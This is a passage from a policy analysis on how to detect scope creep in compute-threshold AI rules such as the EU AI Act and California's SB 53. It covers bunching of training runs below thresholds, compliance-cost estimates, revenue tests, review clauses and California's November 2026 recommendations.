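If developers shrink their training runs to stay under a threshold, unusually many models may fall just below it and unusually few just above. Economists look for the same pattern around thresholds in other rules. In France, where many labour regulations begin at 50 employees, firms with 49 are much more common than firms with 50.

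Suppose a regulator sorts models into bands of training compute, with the top of each band about 1.26 times the bottom. Most bands near the 10^25 FLOP threshold contain eight models, but the one just below it has 15 and the one just above has two. Having seven more models than expected below the threshold and six fewer above it would be consistent with about six developers having reduced their training compute to stay under it.

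Developers who shrink a run to stay below the threshold would probably have planned to exceed it by only a little. Cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP gives up 9% of the compute and should hardly weaken the model, while a developer planning 5 × 10^25 would have to give up 80%. A cluster of runs just below the threshold therefore shows that developers avoided the rule where doing so required only a small cut in compute. It reveals little about how much the rule burdens everyone else.

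A cluster of training runs just below the threshold can also have other causes. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips running for four weeks perform 9.7 × 10^24. Several developers renting that many chips for a month would land just under the EU threshold of 10^25 even if they didn't know it existed. Developers might also choose round budgets, or report 9.9 × 10^24 for a run that was larger. Public databases that count only pre-training can add to the cluster too.

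To tell these causes apart, the evaluator can check whether the cluster appeared only after legislators announced the threshold, and whether similar clusters exist at levels with no legal meaning, such as 3 × 10^25. If the threshold later moves, a cluster caused by avoidance should move with it. The evaluator can also detect false reports by comparing them with cloud invoices.

Public data are too imprecise for much of this. The typical error in Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates can shift a model by more than three of the bands in the example. Its mid-2025 list put models from Aramco, Huawei and Inflection just above 10^25 FLOP, where avoidance should leave a gap. But the companies trained these models before the EU duties applied, so the list is more useful as a baseline than as evidence that nobody avoids the rule now. A regulator with confidential figures could run a much better test.

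### The price of a training run at the threshold

A compute threshold protects small firms only while they cannot afford to cross it. The price of a run at the threshold is

price = threshold / (useful operations per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, well below its advertised peak, and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million.

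Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours and cost $490 million, which implies that each chip performed 5.6 × 10^14 useful operations a second at almost exactly $2 an hour. The updated cost of a 10^25-operation run is therefore $9.8 million, and the whole saving comes from faster training. The last two columns of the table again assume that a dollar buys 49% more compute each year.

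| Threshold (FLOP) | At the assumed inputs | At Grok 4's inputs | Two years later | Four years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^23 | $139,000 | $98,000 | $44,000 | $20,000 |
| 10^25 | $14 million | $9.8 million | $4.4 million | $2.0 million |
| 10^26 | $139 million | $98 million | $44 million | $20 million |

The inputs can easily be wrong by half. A small developer might pay $3 per chip-hour and get only 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second from each chip, because it rents for short periods and has less experience with large clusters. A training run of 10^25 operations would then cost it about $28 million. The evaluator should ask small developers what they pay and use those figures, since the largest companies get better prices. The table also leaves out the costs of staff, data and failed runs.

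As the price of compute falls, an unchanged law covers smaller developers, and the same compliance bill takes a larger share of their budgets. Suppose a developer can spend a fifth of its yearly budget on one training run. Using Grok 4's inputs, it needs a budget of $49 million to reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold at the start, $22 million after two years, and about $10 million after four. If compliance costs $500,000 a year throughout, it takes 1% of the budget of the smallest developer able to cross the threshold at the start and 5% four years later.

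The European Union's lower threshold already covers firms for which compliance could cost more than training. Under the assumed inputs, a $500,000 compliance cost is 3.6% of the price of a 10^25 FLOP training run but 3.6 times the price of a 10^23 FLOP run. A company that uses 4 × 10^22 FLOP to modify a small model pays about $56,000 for compute, so $50,000 in legal advice would nearly double the project's cost. The actual duties at that level may cost much less than $500,000, so measuring their cost matters more there than at the frontier.

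### The published cost estimates

Most published figures are forecasts, and most concern AI products in general, with no compute threshold involved.

| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Forecast or measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Register | Reports on training runs above 10^26 operations and on large clusters | Agency estimate of total hours | Forecast for a proposed rule |
| Renda and colleagues | One AI product under the planned EU law | Standard cost model, checked with a workshop and a questionnaire | Forecast |
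| Trebbi and Zhang | All regulation of American firms, 2002 to 2014 | Estimate from wage bills | Measurement of past costs |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that its 2024 reporting rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. It gave no dollar figure for the rule and no breakdown by task. If 15 companies shared the work equally, the most that BIS thought exceeded the thresholds, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 a quarter. If only five did, each would spend 1,000 hours a year. At an assumed $100 an hour, the annual cost per company would be about $33,000 or $100,000 respectively, which is small compared with a training run that costs over $100 million.

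The deadlines were part of the burden, and a firm without compliance staff would have found them harder to meet. Companies would have had 30 days to answer the agency's questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete response and seven days to clarify an answer. A company that stopped all covered activity would still have had to confirm that it had stopped for seven consecutive quarters.

BIS certified that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of small entities, so it did not prepare the fuller analysis that US law otherwise requires. It reasoned that reaching the thresholds takes vast computing power, which small entities typically lack. That was reasonable in 2024, but it depends on the price of compute and the definition of a small entity. At $139 million, a 10^26 run costs three times the yearly revenue of the largest firm under the $47 million limit. At the four-year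 price of $20 million, it would cost less than half of that revenue. The investor-funded laboratory in the earlier example could cross the threshold at today's prices and still count as small under both the revenue and staff limits.

BIS expected the number of covered companies to grow, and wrote that updating the thresholds might limit that growth. An evaluator would record both statements in the baseline, along with the fact that the rule's definition of a company could include universities.

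#### The dispute over the European figures

The Center for Data Innovation used the 2021 study to calculate that the AI Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. The study's high-growth projections for 2021 to 2025 add up to almost the same amount, but they assume that every AI product in the EU has to meet all five requirements. CEPS, the think tank that led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the main requirements applied only to high-risk systems, perhaps 10% of the total. Applying that share cuts the figure to about €3.1 billion, before subtracting costs that businesses would incur anyway. Years later, The Parliament Magazine still used the larger figure in the title of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

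A second dispute concerned what one small business would pay. The Center for Data Innovation estimated up to €400,000 for a high-risk product that needed a quality management system, the set of procedures a company uses to control how it designs and tests products. The European Commission rejected the claim, as Tech Monitor reported. CEPS replied that the study put the cost of setting up a new system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. The highest setup cost plus a year of maintenance comes to about €400,000, so that number is a fair upper limit on the first-year cost for a company with no existing system, but a poor guide to what a typical company pays each year.

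Voss (2022), a critique by the German member of the European Parliament Axel Voss, expressed a cost of this size as a share of profit. An SME with €10 million in turnover and a 10% margin earns €1 million, so a €400,000 cost would take 40% of its profit but only 4% of its turnover. If the company keeps the system for five years, the average yearly cost is between €110,000 and €137,000, or 11% to 14% of profit, which is still a serious expense. An evaluator should give the cost in money first, then as a share of both revenue and profit, and state how many years it covers.

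Later work has tried to reflect real firms more closely. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The AI Act* describes research by Intellera Consulting, which used a panel of European SMEs that provide AI systems and estimated costs for a standard firm under four scenarios. The Parliament Magazine cites a 2025 German AI Association study that put yearly operating costs at €300,000, certification at more than €200,000 and personnel at €100,000. The magazine doesn't make clear whether the first amount includes the other two, so adding all three could double count. Both studies estimate the cost of rules for AI products, and neither estimates what a developer pays for crossing 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP.

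#### Measuring what firms paid

No one seems to have published a measurement yet of what small developers have paid to comply with SB 53 or the EU's duties for general-purpose models. California's law has been in force for eleven months, and the first companies to comply have mostly been large. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still treats the choice of which companies to cover as an early design decision. Such uncertainty makes it more expensive for a developer to find out whether it has duties.

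An evaluator could start now by asking a sample of firms on both sides of each threshold for invoices and timesheets. Founders asked a year later to recall their compliance costs will probably include work they would have done anyway. The sample should also include companies that abandoned a project or left the market, since surveying only survivors will understate the burden. For comparison, some firms should be so far below the threshold that the rule cannot have affected them. If their spending on lawyers rose by $20,000 and that of similar firms near the threshold rose by $50,000, the rule plausibly accounts for the $30,000 difference.

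### Revenue tests and simplified duties

Start-ups and their defenders argue that compliance costs favour the companies that can most easily pay them. David Sacks objected to the proposed 10^25 threshold partly for this reason, and Voss warned that the cost of quality management could keep new firms out of the market. Supporters of the rules reply that legislators have already exempted small firms from the expensive parts.

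In California, the record supports the defenders. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a $100 million revenue test to the bill's definition of a large developer, to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups. By September, legislators had raised the figure to $500 million, dropped independent audits, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's later analysis describes that penalty as applying to large developers.

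The report still required of developers under $500 million gives only the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer can include these facts in the technical document it publishes with the model. If this takes 20 hours at $100 an hour for each of two models a year, the annual cost is $4,000. Preparing to report safety incidents would probably cost more, because the 15-day deadline drops to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

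As Lawfare also points out, the September version added one group, developers above the compute threshold that have no revenue yet. The July definition would not have counted such a company as a large developer. The amendments therefore reduced the burden on a developer with $300 million in revenue but added light duties for one with no revenue. The final text is the evaluator's baseline, and legislators agreed to these light duties as part of it.

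The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the revenue test, arguing that the bill should focus on a model's risk because small companies can also build dangerous models. Anthropic disagreed, arguing that smaller companies were less likely to build powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. Both sides had a commercial interest in the outcome. Even if the objection is right that the test covers too few companies, it does not show that small firms are paying too much to comply.

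A revenue test creates its own threshold effect. A developer whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million takes on the full set of duties the following year. If those duties cost $3 million, they would take 0.6% of its revenue, which is noticeable but unlikely to make the company turn away customers to stay below the threshold. If the threshold were $5 million, the same duties would cost a developer just above it about 60% of its revenue, which is a good reason to set the threshold high. The test also counts affiliates' revenue, so a 20-person laboratory controlled by a large corporation is classified as a large developer. An evaluator should use the parent's revenue to judge whether such a laboratory can afford to comply, but should also check whether the parent helps with the compliance work.

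Europe has relied more on simplified duties. The preamble to the AI Act calls for simpler ways for SMEs to meet the model duties without excessive cost. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending some of the Act's concessions, such as simpler technical documentation, to companies with up to about 750 staff. Most of those concessions concern high-risk AI systems, so they would do little for a small company whose duties come only from training a general-purpose model. *AI Act*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, repeats the Commission's 2021 conclusion that most SMEs would not be affected, but the Commission reached that conclusion before lawmakers added the model duties.

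The most valuable European relief for small model developers so far may be the increase in the lower threshold from 10^22 FLOP in the draft guidelines to 10^23. A 10^22 run costs about $14,000 under the assumed inputs, which a student project with a modest grant could afford. The increase took developers at that scale out of the indicative test and removed most of their need for legal advice. Falling prices will gradually undo this, since a 10^23 run would cost $20,000 after four years in the earlier projection.

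The same will happen in California. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends on whether the state keeps updating its definition of "frontier". Many of the small developers who eventually cross 10^26 operations could tolerate the light duties at a few thousand dollars a year. The duties would be much harder to bear if legislators later added an audit for that tier. An evaluator should therefore recalculate the cost to the smallest covered developer whenever a duty changes, even if the threshold does not.

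## Turning the indicators into a finding

None of the four indicators can establish scope creep by itself. A longer list of covered developers may result from a vote, and a larger threshold distance may mean only that someone has trained a very large model. To reach a finding, an evaluator records the baseline when legislators adopt the rule, measures all four indicators every year, and separates the causes of each change. The evaluator then asks which explanation best fits the whole pattern.

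### Recording the baseline

The evaluator should publish the baseline before the first year's data arrive, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the results. It should contain the rule's purpose in the legislature's own words, the names of the developers the rule probably covers, the largest known training run, the permitted uses of each type of record, and the expected costs. It should also list the changes legislators planned for and the counting rules, such as whether affiliates count as one firm. The evaluator should give a source and a range for each number.

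SB 53's review clause makes part of this easy in California because it states the purpose of the definitions separately from the threshold. As the California Department of Technology describes the clause, "frontier developer" should apply to developers "who are themselves at the frontier", and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced ones. If the largest training runs are a hundred times bigger by 2030, a company that trains its first model with slightly more than 10^26 operations will meet the definition of "frontier developer" without being at the frontier.

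Other entries take more work. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list put only xAI and, less certainly, Anthropic above 10^26 operations, so the baseline should record one or two known developers and allow for others the list may have missed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch" in September 2025. An evaluator has to estimate what that means in hours and dollars soon, while companies still remember what they did to prepare.

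### Separating the causes

At each yearly review, the evaluator applies the same counting rules and corrects earlier years with the latest data. Suppose a rule meant for frontier developers covered 6 firms at adoption and 31 firms four years later. The industry may have grown, the agency may have widened the rule, or the records may have improved.

Each explanation predicts something different. If the records have improved, some of the additional firms will have trained a qualifying model before adoption. If the agency widened the rule, some firms will drop off the list when the evaluator reapplies the original version. If the industry has grown, some of the additional firms will have first crossed the original threshold after adoption.

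Suppose that, of the 25 additional firms, 3 were above the threshold all along, 5 are covered only because the agency began counting compute used to generate synthetic data, and 17 crossed the original threshold later. The corrected baseline is then 9 firms. If 4 of the 17 were within a factor of ten of the largest run when they crossed, the other 13 were well behind the frontier.

Those 13 are evidence of creep unless the legislature reviewed the threshold and decided to keep it. For the other 5, the evaluator has to find out whether the agency had the authority to change the counting method and openly acknowledged that this would widen the rule. The finding should report the two numbers separately because the remedies differ. The legislature could address the 13 by raising the threshold, and the agency could address the 5 by correcting its guidance.

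An evaluator can also find errors by comparing the indicators. If threshold distance had never risen above 0.7, the largest run would never have exceeded five times the threshold, so no covered model could have been ten times smaller than the largest run. The evaluator would know that either the threshold distance or the classification of the 13 firms was wrong.

### Patterns and verdicts

The table shows what the indicators look like under six explanations.

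| Pattern | Covered developers | Threshold distance | Data use | Small developers' costs | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry growth under a fixed line | Up; the original rule gives the same list | Up, because training runs grew | Unchanged | Up, as smaller firms cross the line | Creep if the purpose was to cover the frontier and nobody reviewed the line; no creep if it was to cover every model above a level of danger |
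| Open expansion by the legislature | Up after a vote | Up if the vote lowered the line | May widen by statute | Usually up | Expansion, not creep |
| Reuse of data without wider coverage | Unchanged | No particular change | New agencies or new purposes | Little change | Creep, unless the new use is compatible with the purpose or openly authorised |
| A lowered line that follows capability | Up | Up, because the line fell | Unchanged | Up for newly covered firms | Adaptation, if the rule targets an ability and tests show that it now needs less compute |
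| A wider reading by an agency | Up after new guidance; the original rule gives a shorter list | Unchanged | Unchanged | Up, including legal fees | Creep, unless the agency published and explained the change and it fits the purpose |
| Dangerous abilities spreading below the line | Unchanged | No particular change | Unchanged | Low | Coverage is too narrow |

Industry growth and a lowered threshold are easy to confuse because both increase threshold distance. Cutting a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP raises the distance by 1, and so would about 17 months of growth if the largest run grew fivefold each year.

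Capability tests can show whether a lower threshold is justified. Suppose the rule is meant to cover models that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the compute needed for a model to pass the relevant test has fallen 20-fold since adoption. The tests would then easily support a tenfold cut in the threshold. If the compute needed has fallen only threefold, the same cut goes more than three times as far as the tests support. The evaluator should also look at decisions to leave the threshold alone. An agency is following the evidence in only one direction if it lowers the threshold when abilities require less compute but ignores tests showing that models near the threshold are harmless.

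A real rule will often fit two rows. For example, a legislature might openly lower a threshold while an agency quietly shares the reports with the police. The evaluator should then give a separate verdict on each dimension of reach, because the vote to lower the threshold did not authorise the new use of the data.

### Trigger values

A trigger value is the level of an indicator at which the evaluator must investigate and publish an explanation. Legislators should choose these values when they adopt the rule, before anyone knows who would be embarrassed if an indicator reached them. The values below are examples.

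| Measure | Possible trigger | Reason for not setting it lower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over-inclusion rate | At least 25%, and at least three firms | If a rule covers eight firms, one misclassified firm adds 12.5 percentage points |
| Under-inclusion | One developer outside the rule passes a test for a dangerous ability | A single case can matter |
| Threshold distance | A rise of 1 since the baseline | The typical error in a benchmark-based compute estimate shifts it by 0.34 |
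| Secondary use | At least 5% of accesses fall outside the original purpose, even if every unexplained access was proper | A few mistakes by staff are not a new purpose |
| Small developers' costs | Twice the baseline estimate | Early estimates of compliance costs are rough |

If secondary use passes 5% only when the evaluator assumes that unexplained accesses were improper, the agency should first repair its logs.

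These triggers will sometimes give false alarms. Suppose each of the four indicators has a 10% chance of a false alarm in any year, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%, in a year and 88% over five years. One trigger therefore can't automatically lead to a finding of creep. Waiting for a second year's reading helps, but less than it would if the errors were independent, because an error in the estimate for one important model will usually still be there a year later.

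The evaluator should measure changes from the baseline instead of from the previous year. A threshold distance that rises by 0.7 every year would never set off a trigger of 1 in yearly comparisons, even after the largest run had grown several hundredfold.

### Why one score would hide the conflict

Legislators may want a single creep score because it is easy to follow from year to year, but the score can stay the same while the rule's errors change. Suppose it averages the over-inclusion and under-inclusion rates. At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, half the covered developers are outside the rule's purpose and the rule misses none of the developers it was written for, so the score is 25. The legislature then raises the threshold to 10^26. Over-inclusion falls to 10%, but the rule now misses 40% of the developers it was written for, so the score is still 25.

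Changing the weights would not solve this, because the political disagreement is about what the weights should be. Someone worried mainly about start-ups would give the most weight to costs and over-inclusion, while someone worried mainly about catastrophes would give the most to under-inclusion. The same rise in threshold distance would also have to count differently in a composite score depending on whether the rule is meant to track the largest runs or a dangerous ability.

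### How agencies and companies could game the measures

An agency that expects criticism for covering too many firms can rely on "voluntary" guidance. Small developers may follow it because they expect it to become binding or don't want to annoy the regulator. The number of covered firms then stays the same while costs rise. To detect this, the evaluator can ask firms below the threshold which government documents they follow and why. An agency can also announce a broader interpretation of the rule deep in a technical annex and claim it made the decision openly. The evaluator should keep dated copies of all guidance and check whether the agency's own summary admitted that more firms would be covered.

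A company that wants to escape the rule can divide its training among affiliates or choose a way of counting compute that gives a lower total. A company that wants the rule repealed can exaggerate its compliance costs by including the salaries of safety staff it already employed. It may describe the same staff to investors as part of normal product development, so the evaluator should compare the two descriptions.

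The largest developers can also distort threshold distance by not disclosing their training runs. If a company secretly completed a run of 5 × 10^27 operations, the true distance for California's threshold would be 1.7, while the public figure would remain 0.7. The threshold would seem closer to the frontier than it was. A company that wanted its smaller rivals to remain covered would have a reason to keep the run secret.

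Agencies and companies don't always want to hide the same things, so the evaluator can compare their accounts. An agency might leave secondary uses out of its logs, but a developer will remember if an immigration officer asked about one of its incident reports. Asking every covered firm which officials have contacted it, and about which documents, is therefore an easy way to check the agency's records.

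### Access to records

Most of the necessary evidence is confidential. The evaluator needs the names included in each count, the developers' compute calculations, the access logs, unpublished sharing agreements, and any internal agency estimate of how many firms new guidance would bring into scope. To measure costs, the evaluator also needs invoices from firms that have no duties. A regulator normally has no power to demand these invoices, so the firms will have to volunteer them, and they are more likely to do so if the evaluator promises not to pass them to the regulator.

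SB 53 allows developers to redact what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted information for five years, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers began publishing under the law in 2026, so the earliest unredacted material could disappear in 2031. A review that started after that might have only the public versions. An outside reviewer would probably need explicit permission in the statute to see the restricted summaries of internal-use risks.

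The law should list the review as a permitted use of the data. Otherwise, searching companies' incident reports for evidence of secondary uses might itself be a secondary use. The access log should also include the evaluator's searches.

An evaluator with both expertise and distance from the parties may be hard to find. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, came out on November 10. By then one of its writers worked at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, another was at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group was at OpenAI. Such ties are normal in a small field and do not show that the report is biased, but a retrospective evaluator should disclose them and should not let people assess decisions they helped make.

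### Powers to change a definition

A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change which developers the law covered, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The draft defined a large developer as one that had trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General could have replaced that definition by regulation, and would have reconsidered it every year. If the Attorney General did nothing, the original definition would have continued.

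The draft limited this power by requiring the new definition to apply to well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General concluded that poorer developers, or those significantly behind the frontier, might also create substantial catastrophic risk, the draft required a proposal to the legislature, since only a new law could cover those developers.

By September, legislators had removed the power and instead required the Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations. The committee's analysis lists this among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents.

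Delegated powers of this type are an early warning because they take effect before the indicators change. An agency may propose a new definition in March, adopt it in September and receive the first reports from newly covered companies a year later. An evaluator who waited for the count to rise would miss the period in which small developers could still object. Where such a power exists, the evaluator should read each proposed change and calculate its effect on current developers relative to the original rule.

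A delegated power is not by itself evidence of creep. An agency can use it to narrow a rule, and without it a fixed threshold becomes outdated if the legislature is too busy or divided to act. Under fivefold annual growth, each year without legislative action would add 0.7 to California's threshold distance. Removing the Attorney General's power therefore reduced the risk of creep by regulation but increased the risk of creep by neglect.

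The table compares who can change the main definitions.

| Definition | Who can change it | Main check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | The legislature | A vote on a new bill |
| California, July 2025 draft | The Attorney General, from 2027 | No smaller or less advanced developers without a new law |
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission, by delegated act | The European Parliament or the Council can block the change |
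| EU, 10^23 FLOP | The European Commission, by revising its guidelines | The guidelines are not binding, and courts have the last word on the Act |

Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the upper threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, normally have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three, which makes a quiet change difficult. The standard for amending the threshold is a weaker safeguard. The article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify an amendment, but these can justify either a lower threshold or a higher one, depending on the rule's purpose. An evaluator should therefore record now which purpose the Commission gives for the current threshold.

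The EU's lower threshold is easier to change. The Commission narrowed the rule when it revised its draft guidelines, and it could widen the rule by revising them again. Providers could argue in court that the Commission has misread the Act, but a small company might comply because that costs less than a lawsuit.

Article 112 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires the Commission to evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years afterwards. The Commission must consider how many companies enter the market and how many of them are small or medium-sized. These counts are closer to what an evaluator of scope creep needs than anything on California's list, although a company can enter the AI market without training a model above either threshold. The main drawback is the four-year interval. With fivefold annual growth, the largest training run would become 625 times larger in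 that time, so the Commission would have to use its amendment power between reviews to keep the threshold near the frontier.

### SB 53's yearly review

California's review is more frequent but narrower. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology has to advise the legislature whether three of the law's definitions need changing: those of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider five matters:

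- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to determine who is covered
- whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer

These are sensible tests of a definition, but none expressly requires the department to count covered developers, trace secondary uses of reports or find out what small firms pay to comply. A definition could satisfy all five and still cover 60 companies behind the frontier, as long as those companies knew in advance that they were covered and outsiders could verify it.

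The department could include the missing indicators anyway. It has to assess evidence relevant to the purposes of the law, and sparing smaller companies is one of the aims in the legislature's findings. It also can't easily judge whether a definition still fits developers at the frontier without knowing who they are and how large their training runs have become. Secondary use is harder to include, because it has little to do with the three definitions.

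The first of the five matters could itself change coverage. The department has to align its recommendations with a definition in federal law to the extent consistent with the state law's purposes. If Congress added a minimum revenue for every frontier developer, as one House draft would, the department might have to recommend that California exempt developers it now covers. The legislature would have to vote on any change, so it would be made openly. An evaluator should still record federal alignment as the cause, because the exemption would not show that small developers had become less dangerous.

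The California Department of Technology's method of collecting comments is also poorly suited to measuring costs. The department accepted comments through an online form until June 1, 2026. It told people not to submit confidential or proprietary information and said it might publish all responses under the submitters' names. A start-up could not safely attach its legal invoices under those conditions, so the department would need a confidential survey to find out what firms are spending.

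The emergency office's yearly report on incidents also begins in January 2027, as does the Attorney General's on reports from companies' employees. Both will contain only aggregated information, so a legislator who read all three documents might still not learn how many developers the law covers or which agencies have seen their reports.

The Department of Technology does not seem to have published its first report as of December 5, 2026, but the report is not due until January 1.

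### California's November 2026 recommendations

California's government has meanwhile proposed a much larger change. On September 18, Governor Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency to recommend amendments to the state's AI safety laws, and on November 18 he released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Its recommendations include mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and emergency shutdown orders. The state would also gain the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

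Official descriptions differ about whom the standards would cover. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces "Baseline standards for all AI developers", which, read literally, would cover companies far below any compute threshold. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which commissioned the work, counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies in California, and there are many smaller ones.

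The questions in the order itself were narrower and concerned onsite evaluators at large frontier developers, independent checks on the documents frontier companies already file, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a broader definition of reportable incidents. Reactions to the report also suggest that it keeps a separate category for the largest developers. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, agrees that heavy spending on AI research should make a company a large frontier developer whatever its revenue.

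Most likely, the strictest duties would apply to frontier developers, and a press officer described the basic standards too broadly. The state may instead want basic standards for everyone and stricter ones for the largest companies. Because a press release is not a legal definition, an evaluator should record both readings and replace them with the text of a bill when there is one.

The effect of the spending test depends on its exact wording. SB 53's heavier duties depend on both compute and revenue. If spending replaced only the $500 million revenue test, the law would cover no new companies, but it would increase the burden on some companies with little revenue by moving them from the lighter duties to the heavier ones. If spending also replaced the compute threshold, the law would also reach companies it does not cover now, including any that build leading models with less compute.

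On either reading, the proposal fits open expansion better than creep. The governor published the recommendations and named the outside experts who advised on them. Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that Newsom presented them as a blueprint for state legislation. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, promised to work with the legislature to write standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority into law. The rules' scope has not widened yet, so an evaluator would record this as a proposed expansion and leave the baseline unchanged.

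The proposal would change the law's purpose as well as its burdens. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks so that lawmakers can make better policy later. With the power to shut down models or cap research, an agency could use that evidence to control developers directly. Legislators may have good reasons for the change after this year's incidents, and part of it would correct under-inclusion, since the current definition did not cover the hack of Hugging Face. But they should state the new purpose in the bill, because otherwise a later evaluator would have to guess whether an agency's demands on a developer were within the law's aims.

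Scope creep could still occur in two ways. First, AVERI urged the governor to call a special session or use existing authorities. A special session would be as open as an ordinary one, but an agency that tried to impose the recommendations under its current powers might be stretching them. Second, if a bill granted the recommended power to set mandatory standards for "AI developers" without defining the term, an agency could later extend those standards to small companies without another vote. The July 2025 draft's limit would be a good model because it let the Attorney General keep the definition current but let only the legislature extend it to smaller developers.

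No public body seems to have applied all four indicators to any compute rule yet. California could be the first if legislators used the coming bill to also amend the review clause. They could require a confidential list of covered developers, a yearly count of the reports officials pass to other agencies, and a survey of costs on both sides of the threshold. Collecting this information before the stricter duties begin would give a later evaluator a baseline for the expanded law.
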